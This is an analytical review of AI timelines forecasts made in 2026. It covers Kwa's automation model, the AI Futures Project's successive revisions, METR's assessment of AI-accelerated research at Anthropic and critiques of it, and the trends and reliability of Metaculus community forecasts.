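*E* is the effective compute of the best AI, *E*half is the amount at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how steeply automation rises with *E*. Kwa assumed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. His range for *v* implies that going from half the work to 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 500,000 times. In his model, software efficiency initially improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that rate held, a 500,000-fold increase would take about five years.

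The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa made the model deliberately cautious by assuming that AI never automates the last fraction of the work, that there is no superexponential growth, and that the tasks left to people fully limit the pace. That last assumption puts the gain from automation at the bottom of Davidson's range, so automating 99% of the work makes the research staff 100 times as productive. But the model also assumes that extra compute can make up for scarce labour more easily than in the AI Futures Model, which favours earlier dates.

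Kwa's date is most sensitive to *v* and the rate at which research gets harder. Slow automation or steeply diminishing returns alone would usually leave the median before 2036, and only the two together would push it later. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

This supports the AI Futures Project's claim that full automation of research could come within about a decade, and it shows that a forecast in the early 2030s does not require an infinite task horizon. It is less useful for choosing between Kokotajlo's forecast of 2029 and Lifland's of 2032, partly because 99% automation of research is a different milestone from an AC. Kwa also took his inputs from other timelines models and asking colleagues, and his compute projection after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Project's.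 His *v* replaces the required horizon with another number that nobody has measured well. He could not check the model against earlier years because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

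## Why the same forecasters moved to earlier dates in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. In April they decided that task horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. In August they added two new ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder (AC) would have to be. In November they responded to evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August and November updates, also gave his own dates.

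| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | mid-2032 | none |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also qualify as an AC, so the November revision is larger than the dates alone suggest.

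### April: faster growth and a lower requirement

METR's revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1, showed time horizons growing faster than the original set did. Newly tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. According to the AI Futures Project, this moved Lifland's median from early 2032, slightly before the date in the table, to mid-2030.

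Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log2(3)). At four months per doubling, that moves the forecast about six months earlier.

The change saves less time if each doubling is quicker than the one before, because it removes the last doublings, which are the quickest. The table compares Kokotajlo's two changes, starting from an 80% horizon of half an hour and leaving out AI's help with research.

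| Change | Months saved if every doubling is equally hard | Months saved if each is 8% easier |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 | 20 | 13 |
| Requirement then cut from three years to one | 6 | 2 |

Either way, most of the change comes from the doubling time, which METR had measured. The lower requirement rested on Kokotajlo's impression of one model. Lifland's median moved at least as much as Kokotajlo's, although the group reported no change to Lifland's requirement.

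The forecasters also mentioned evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers the group respects at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the group did. The forecasters gave this a little weight, reasoning that they would have good reason to doubt an AC by 2029 if nobody at these companies expected one.

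### Measuring progress against the AI 2027 scenario

Another method was to compare events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a note raising the figure to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

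The total combines some very different results:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, reaching 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company.
- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The 80% task horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph that the group had published.

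To get a date, the forecasters divide the time an event takes in the scenario by the relative pace. The August calculation puts an AC at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the scenario was published in April 2025. At 75% of that pace, an AC would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo noted that a 60% pace would give early 2028.

This check is useful, but the average depends on which predictions it includes and how the forecasters group them. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the pace from 65% to 75%. A company's valuation is also weak evidence of when AI will replace its programmers. On a more relevant measure, how much AI speeds up software research, progress was well behind the scenario. The forecasters said this was mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the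 scenario.

The method also assumes that the relative pace stays constant, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. If the pace stayed at 65%, the scenario's transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The scenario also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026. As of August, the forecasters had seen no sign of this.

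### August: coding uplift instead of task horizons

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described two "huge weaknesses" in using task horizons: nobody knew which horizon an AC would need, and people disagreed strongly about whether each doubling would be easier than the last. Redwood Research estimated that horizons on easily checked software tasks were 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. This adds to the first difficulty, because the horizon an AC would need depends on the kind of task.

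They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remaining gain grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The gain (uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

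With this method, the forecast date depends less on the chosen requirement. The AI Futures Model's median for uplift at AC was 32, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months. By comparison, raising the required task horizon from one month to 125 years adds almost five years if growth is exponential. As the table shows, the date depends more on present uplift than on the uplift required.

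| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

The forecasters drew all the alternative values from evidence they had considered. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff gave answers averaging 4 in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research work, and Kokotajlo assumed the figure for coding alone would be higher.

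### How far to trust the staff surveys

The growth rate relied even more on surveys. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, an uplift of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, the forecasters adjusted the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had estimated slower growth.

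Kokotajlo argued that employees could exaggerate their gains without distorting the estimated growth rate. If they always report three times the true gain, the doubling time stays the same. But the figure of 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the figure of 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently.

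In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the limited answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Greenblatt also doubted the claim that AI made Anthropic employees 4 times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed that AI made researchers work about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the overall figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

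A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post raised the more basic objection that an AI that makes programmers 20 times as productive may still be useless without them. If so, a company could not dismiss its programmers, however high the uplift. The reader thought evidence of AI working independently should count for much more. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. If some essential tasks prove unusually hard to automate, uplift could pass 20 well before an AC arrives.

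### Revenue, and three similar dates

The forecasters' other new method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI developer. They found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC. Because the method relates revenue to capability instead of time, the forecast changes if computing power grows more slowly or AI speeds up research.

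Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, but the method includes neither. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters assumed a current rate of five to seven times a year because they expected growth to slow. If revenue grows sixfold a year, overestimating or underestimating the required revenue by a factor of ten moves the forecast date by about 15 months.

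Each forecaster gave uplift the most weight of the three methods. The methods produced similar AC dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident because he had chosen his inputs without calculating what they implied. The group acknowledged that its members might still have chosen inputs that favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before settling his inputs. All three methods also use the same projections of compute and research labour, so an error in those projections would affect every date.

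Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 is six months earlier than the simple uplift model's result. The full model allows uplift to grow faster as an AC approaches and includes AI's effect on research. He also moved his median a month earlier because of the comparison with *AI 2027*.

| August forecast for AC | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
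| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead thought his model's results were too confident and cut its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He worried, among other things, that AI might improve faster at technical work than at judgement and at doing what its users intend. Uplift would then slow once these weaknesses became the main obstacle. However, early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at choosing research directions, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

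### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

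METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum, reports that scores rose by 15 points per year before October 2025 and by 29 points per year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

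The interval does not cover all the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

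Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos Preview. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that explanation harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the report, though other factors had probably contributed when the pace picked up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

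Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The contract had also included a check of how Anthropic allocated its computing power, but Anthropic withdrew it. According to the Korean summary, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was desirable.

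### Why a doubling is a large effect

Before the investigation, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much greater increase in the speed of research work. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

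Her argument has several steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they normally contribute half of progress, for example, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the amount of computing power for experiments does not change, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. That gives a factor of four to nine.
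3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need still more help to keep the same pace, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten.

Here, ten times the labour means every researcher works ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less because they would have to coordinate their work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12. Cotra found the agreement with her own figure surprisingly good but considered her figure very uncertain.

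### From a 1.7-fold speed-up to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used its findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives the same answer. Total progress was 1.9 times as fast, and if AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it adds about 0.7. With METR's less likely values of 1.3 and 3 for total progress, AI's effect would be 1.24 or 2.6.

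Even Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive in the group, implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large in November 2026. The speed-up also put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August the forecasters had judged events to be behind the scenario, but that comparison averaged many kinds of prediction, while the November one used only the speed-up.

The forecasters then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways.

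| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
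| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from AI, so their dates may be too late. They may instead be too early if staff exaggerate or the recent pace does not last. Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep speeding up software progress without a matching increase in hardware.

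The last method keeps only those of the group's existing simulations that match METR's finding. These tend to have AI that is already about as good as a typical researcher at choosing experiments, which is why they reach a SAR so soon. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, the date moved later because the simulations that fitted both figures had slower growth.

This is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the result depends heavily on the speed-up being close to 1.7. The forecasters had considered such a value very unlikely, and METR's range includes much smaller values. Someone who trusted the August model would settle on a date between its forecast and the filtered result. The group's members put less weight on the February date than the filter alone would suggest, since they forecast only that a SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027.

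They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the largest single reason for the change. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and had not established why the August model was wrong.

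### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's conclusions, but he changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out that METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause but not the compute used for experiments. He thought it very likely that Anthropic's experiment compute had grown faster than usual, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

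He used a formula from Greenblatt, which he sets out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026):

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling experiment compute makes software progress about 1.37 times as fast. Because software is only part of AI progress, Tadepalli estimates that the doubling makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. After accounting for the extra experiments, he attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%.

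Anthropic might not have provided the extra computing power if AI had not made its researchers more productive, so some of that contribution is still indirectly due to AI. But the distinction matters for a forecast because better AI can keep raising productivity, while there is a limit to how much a company can increase the share of its computing power that goes to experiments. The check that Anthropic withdrew might have helped to show how much it had increased that share.

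Tadepalli also considers the reported uplift implausible. Anthropic's staff answered the polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. He suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive, though the two are equivalent. Even a sevenfold uplift would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than its best AI models.

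OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. The typical answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, the extra labour must make up for that loss:

labour^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1

This gives a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The question compared two AI models, so it does not measure the full benefit over working without AI. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Still, asking people what they would trade for AI may produce more careful answers than asking them to choose a multiple.

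*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread, offered another explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it did by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have gained the same benefit later.

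Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as earlier ones makes nostalgebraist's explanation plausible. The explanation also fits METR's view that other factors contributed to the initial speed-up. However, METR believed that AI's help explained most of the pace in October 2026, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. The public data alone cannot rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

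### Evidence from Google DeepMind and from Anthropic itself

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose published results on automating research seem to him closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. The company nevertheless caught up with its competitors' public models in 2026. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company that started with weaker models should have fallen further behind. He accepts that DeepMind's competitors probably still have better internal models.

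Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, which the company can meet through observed or expected acceleration. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed this early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic made a weaker claim in a securities filing the week of METR's report, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

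### From automated research to expert-level AI

Even if METR was right about the cause, its evidence concerned AI research. Tadepalli argues that this evidence should not change the mind of anyone who expects progress to slow between a SAR and a TED-AI. Automated researchers may excel at improving performance on tasks with clear answers but still lack the data to train AI for other kinds of work. Collecting that data could take time, no matter how fast the researchers think.

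This objection applies more to the 35% to 65% forecast for TED-AI than to the forecast for a SAR. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a SAR to TED-AI as further AI research, so a faster start to automation also brings TED-AI forward. METR did not test that assumption. Tadepalli thinks a shortage of suitable data is plausible but says he has not studied the question enough to take a firm position.

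The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the move towards earlier dates but worried that some people were going too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he gives a SAR somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and objects to treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He would still be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development.

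He also thought many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid internal progress. Anyone who had believed those statements had less reason to change their dates in November. The AI Futures Project had given such claims only limited weight in April, so METR's confirmation changed its forecasts more.

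## Metaculus community forecasts

Since 2020 Metaculus has asked forecasters when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI and the first general AI. Forecasters do not have to build a model or explain their numbers. Their date for general AI moved much earlier in 2022 and 2023, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, though they are for different milestones.

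### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus scores forecasters once the outcome is known. Forecasters don't stake money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of years. The site publishes a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and normally leaves out bots. It also shows the quartiles. The community gives the event a 25% chance of happening before the lower quartile and a 25% chance after the upper one.

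The community prediction can change even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from the site's guide, three people put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%. A forecast date can also move when new people join or old forecasts lose weight.

### The conditions for "weakly general" AI

To count as weakly general, an AI must be able to:

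- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the standard that would win the silver Loebner Prize;
- answer Winograd schemas, which are questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten such exams in training;
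- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must have all these skills and be able to explain how it works.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest condition because it is the only one in which people try to make the AI fail. The test is also hard to judge, and Metaculus' administrators had to work out the standard from transcripts of earlier contests. They resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous", which the site uses when the facts are too unclear to settle a question.

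In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick reportedly said that AI had met every condition except the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. However, the question requires a single model to meet all the conditions. If he is right about the game, the date may depend partly on whether any developer teaches a general model to play it.

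### The conditions for general AI

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set harder conditions. A single system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic equipment;
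- average at least 90% on a set of questions from many subjects compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, with one answer to each.

The question's wording seems to have changed over time. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also requires at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which records the terms as of March 2026, does not include this condition. Older and newer forecasts may therefore be for slightly different questions.

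A credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the conditions is enough to settle the question, as is a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts of his choice, even if nobody has demonstrated all four abilities. The resolution date is the date of the system's first public description, which may come some time after developers build it.

The robotics task makes the question hard to compare with the AI Futures Project's milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could take over a company's research without being able to build a model car. An AI could also pass all four tests but be too expensive or unreliable to transform the economy. In mid-2026, the median forecast of 35 Metaculus forecasters was that the world economy would be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI, below the 20% to 30% that Cotra's definition of TAI requires.

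### The dates since 2022

The table gives the community's medians, with quartiles in brackets and a dash where a median is missing. The rows nearest to the start of 2023 and 2024 date from October 2022 and June 2024, respectively.

| Date of forecast | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2039 or 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| Between March and July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
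| June 2024 | 2027 | 2031 |
| December 2024 (approximate) | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | January 2032 (July 2027 to April 2043) |
| February 2025 | 2026 (2025 to 2029) | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| September 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to May 2030) | — |
| October 2025 | August 2027 (March 2026 to March 2031) | October 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | — | April 2033 |
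| 15 March 2026 | — | September 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| After 10 November 2026 | — | April 2030 |

The 2022 medians come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and Epoch AI. Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) recorded the dates shortly after GPT-4's release, and The Decoder reported the next pair. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives the June 2024 forecasts. The remaining figures come from the question pages or stored copies of them, including Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

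### When the dates moved

Most of the early shift toward sooner forecast dates came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Decoder reported that, about a year before its article, the community expected weakly general AI in October 2042 and general AI in mid-2057. By October 2022, the dates were 2028 and about 2039. They were earlier still when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

Readers of Leong's post disagreed about the cause. One saw a turning point around December 2021 but could not explain it, because the obvious candidates, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla study, appeared only in 2022. Another suggested chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, but thought the forecasts were too noisy to date the change to a particular month. A third said most people had reacted to the public release of the models, because they could only tell real progress from hype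 by using them directly.

One commenter fitted a straight line to the community's forecast dates for general AI and found that they moved 5.5 years earlier each calendar year. At that rate, the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts since 2022 put that point at 31 October 2023. In mid-October 2025 the median forecast was October 2033, so the earlier revisions had not predicted the later ones well.

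The general AI date moved 21 months earlier between the copies of Metaculus from about December 2024 and from February 2025. OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o3 in December. By October 2025, the date was 42 months later than in February. Between February and October, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, OpenAI released GPT-5, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own AGI dates later. The weakly general AI date also moved later, from 2026 in the February copy to April 2027 in the September copy.

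In 2026 the forecast date for general AI moved earlier again, by seven months between 26 February and 15 March alone. Shortly before that, Claude Opus 4.6 had come out and METR had estimated its task horizon at 12 hours. The latest median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is 15 April 2030. It came after METR's November report on Anthropic and the AI Futures Project's response.

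None of these coincidences shows what changed forecasters' minds. Metaculus lets users list and vote on "key factors", but these don't help much. In March 2026 the factors with the most votes were a war between China and Taiwan and strong American regulation of AI companies. The page marked both as making general AI arrive earlier, so the labels may be reversed.

The median forecast date for general AI moved both earlier and later between February 2025 and November 2026, but ended only 11 days later than it started. The expected wait therefore fell from about five years to about three and a half. The gap between the quartiles narrowed from nearly 16 years in December 2024 to about eight and a half in mid-2026, mainly because forecasters gave less probability to dates after 2036.

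The community's forecast date for weakly general AI has kept moving later. In March 2023 the median date was a little over two years away, and more than three years later it was still over a year away. Two of the medians in the table, mid-2025 and January 2026, passed while the question was still open. That alone does not make them bad forecasts, since a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

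### A question about training compute

Metaculus has one question close to the compute requirement that Cotra and Davidson tried to estimate. In *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, forecasters predict how many FLOP the largest machine-learning training run before that year will use. GWP (gross world product) is the output of the world economy, and 30% growth is the top of Cotra's range for TAI.

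| Date of forecast | Median FLOP | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| About July 2025 | 1.5 × 10^29 | — | — |
| About November 2025 | 3.7 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^28 to 9.3 × 10^31 | 7 |
| June 2026 | 5.5 × 10^30 | 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39 | 8 |

The median rose 37-fold in about a year, but with so few forecasters, one newcomer can change the figures a lot. Between Metaculus' November and June figures, the number of forecasters rose by one and the upper quartile rose about 12-million-fold. That quartile is far above 10^32 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest run that modern hardware allows.

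The question also concerns how much compute developers will use, which may be more than they need. If the economy takes years to respond to TAI, developers may keep enlarging their training runs in the meantime. The question also appears to count physical FLOP, while Cotra's median of roughly 10^35 assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms were 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as in 2020, a run of 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP would be equivalent to 5.5 × 10^33 to 5.5 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The community's figure is therefore compatible with Cotra's but is only weak evidence for it.

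A larger group forecasts the date of TAI itself in Metaculus' *Transformative AI Date* (2023). Its median moved from June 2037 in about July 2025 to June 2039 by June 2026. The date for general AI, however, moved earlier between October 2025 and mid-2026. Another 67 forecasters expected about five years between AGI and world economic growth above 25%. By the community's own forecasts, a Metaculus date for general AI is therefore a poor substitute for a TAI date.

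### How far to trust the community

Metaculus' staff tested the site's record on AI questions and found that the community had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 88 questions about dates or quantities, the community scored 0.096 on a similar measure, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

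The community therefore did better than simple guessing, especially on questions that asked for a date. The staff acknowledged that a good average does not guarantee an accurate forecast on any one question, and one analyst noted that the community had been overconfident on its worst date and quantity questions. A reader pointed out that Metaculus had a conflict of interest in grading itself.

These scores come from resolved questions. The general AI question can stay open until 2199, so people who have forecast on it since 2020 still have no score to learn from.

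Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in this one. Other groups gave later dates in 2022 and early 2023. Samotsvety, a team selected for its results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, had a median of 2043 when Metaculus' was 2039, though the two forecasts used somewhat different Turing tests. Epoch AI's staff trusted Samotsvety more, giving it a weight of 0.40 and Metaculus 0.23 in a combined forecast. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were much more sceptical, giving only a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

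The community's forecasts are also sometimes inconsistent with each other. In March 2023 the median dates for weakly general and general AI were about eight years apart, but on a separate question the community forecast only 42.6 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. One of Leong's readers objected that superintelligence should not arrive before general AI. By mid-2026 the two gaps were closer, at 38 and 28 months respectively. Part of the remaining mismatch may be harmless, because different people answer each question and the median of a gap need not equal the gap between two medians.

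The record suggests that the Metaculus community's forecasts are at most loosely connected to published models. This matters because agreement between them would not be independent evidence if the community simply copied the models. In October 2022, the community's median for general AI was close to the 2040 that Cotra had published for TAI in August. But in the months after *AI 2027* appeared, the community's date moved later, away from the scenario's dates. Between mid-2026, when the AI Futures Project had just made a much larger revision, and November 2026, the community's date moved only seven months earlier. But both groups react to the same new models and METR results, so they can make the same mistakes without copying each other.

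### Later dates from panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, it reported median forecasts of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters for AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile across mainly non-physical occupations. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the milestone also requires that the AI cost no more than five times as much as a person.

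Those medians are 17 to 20 years later than Metaculus' date from about the same time. The panel's milestone requires no robotics, but it covers far more work than the four tests. The medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so allowing for a later arrival would make them later. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic.

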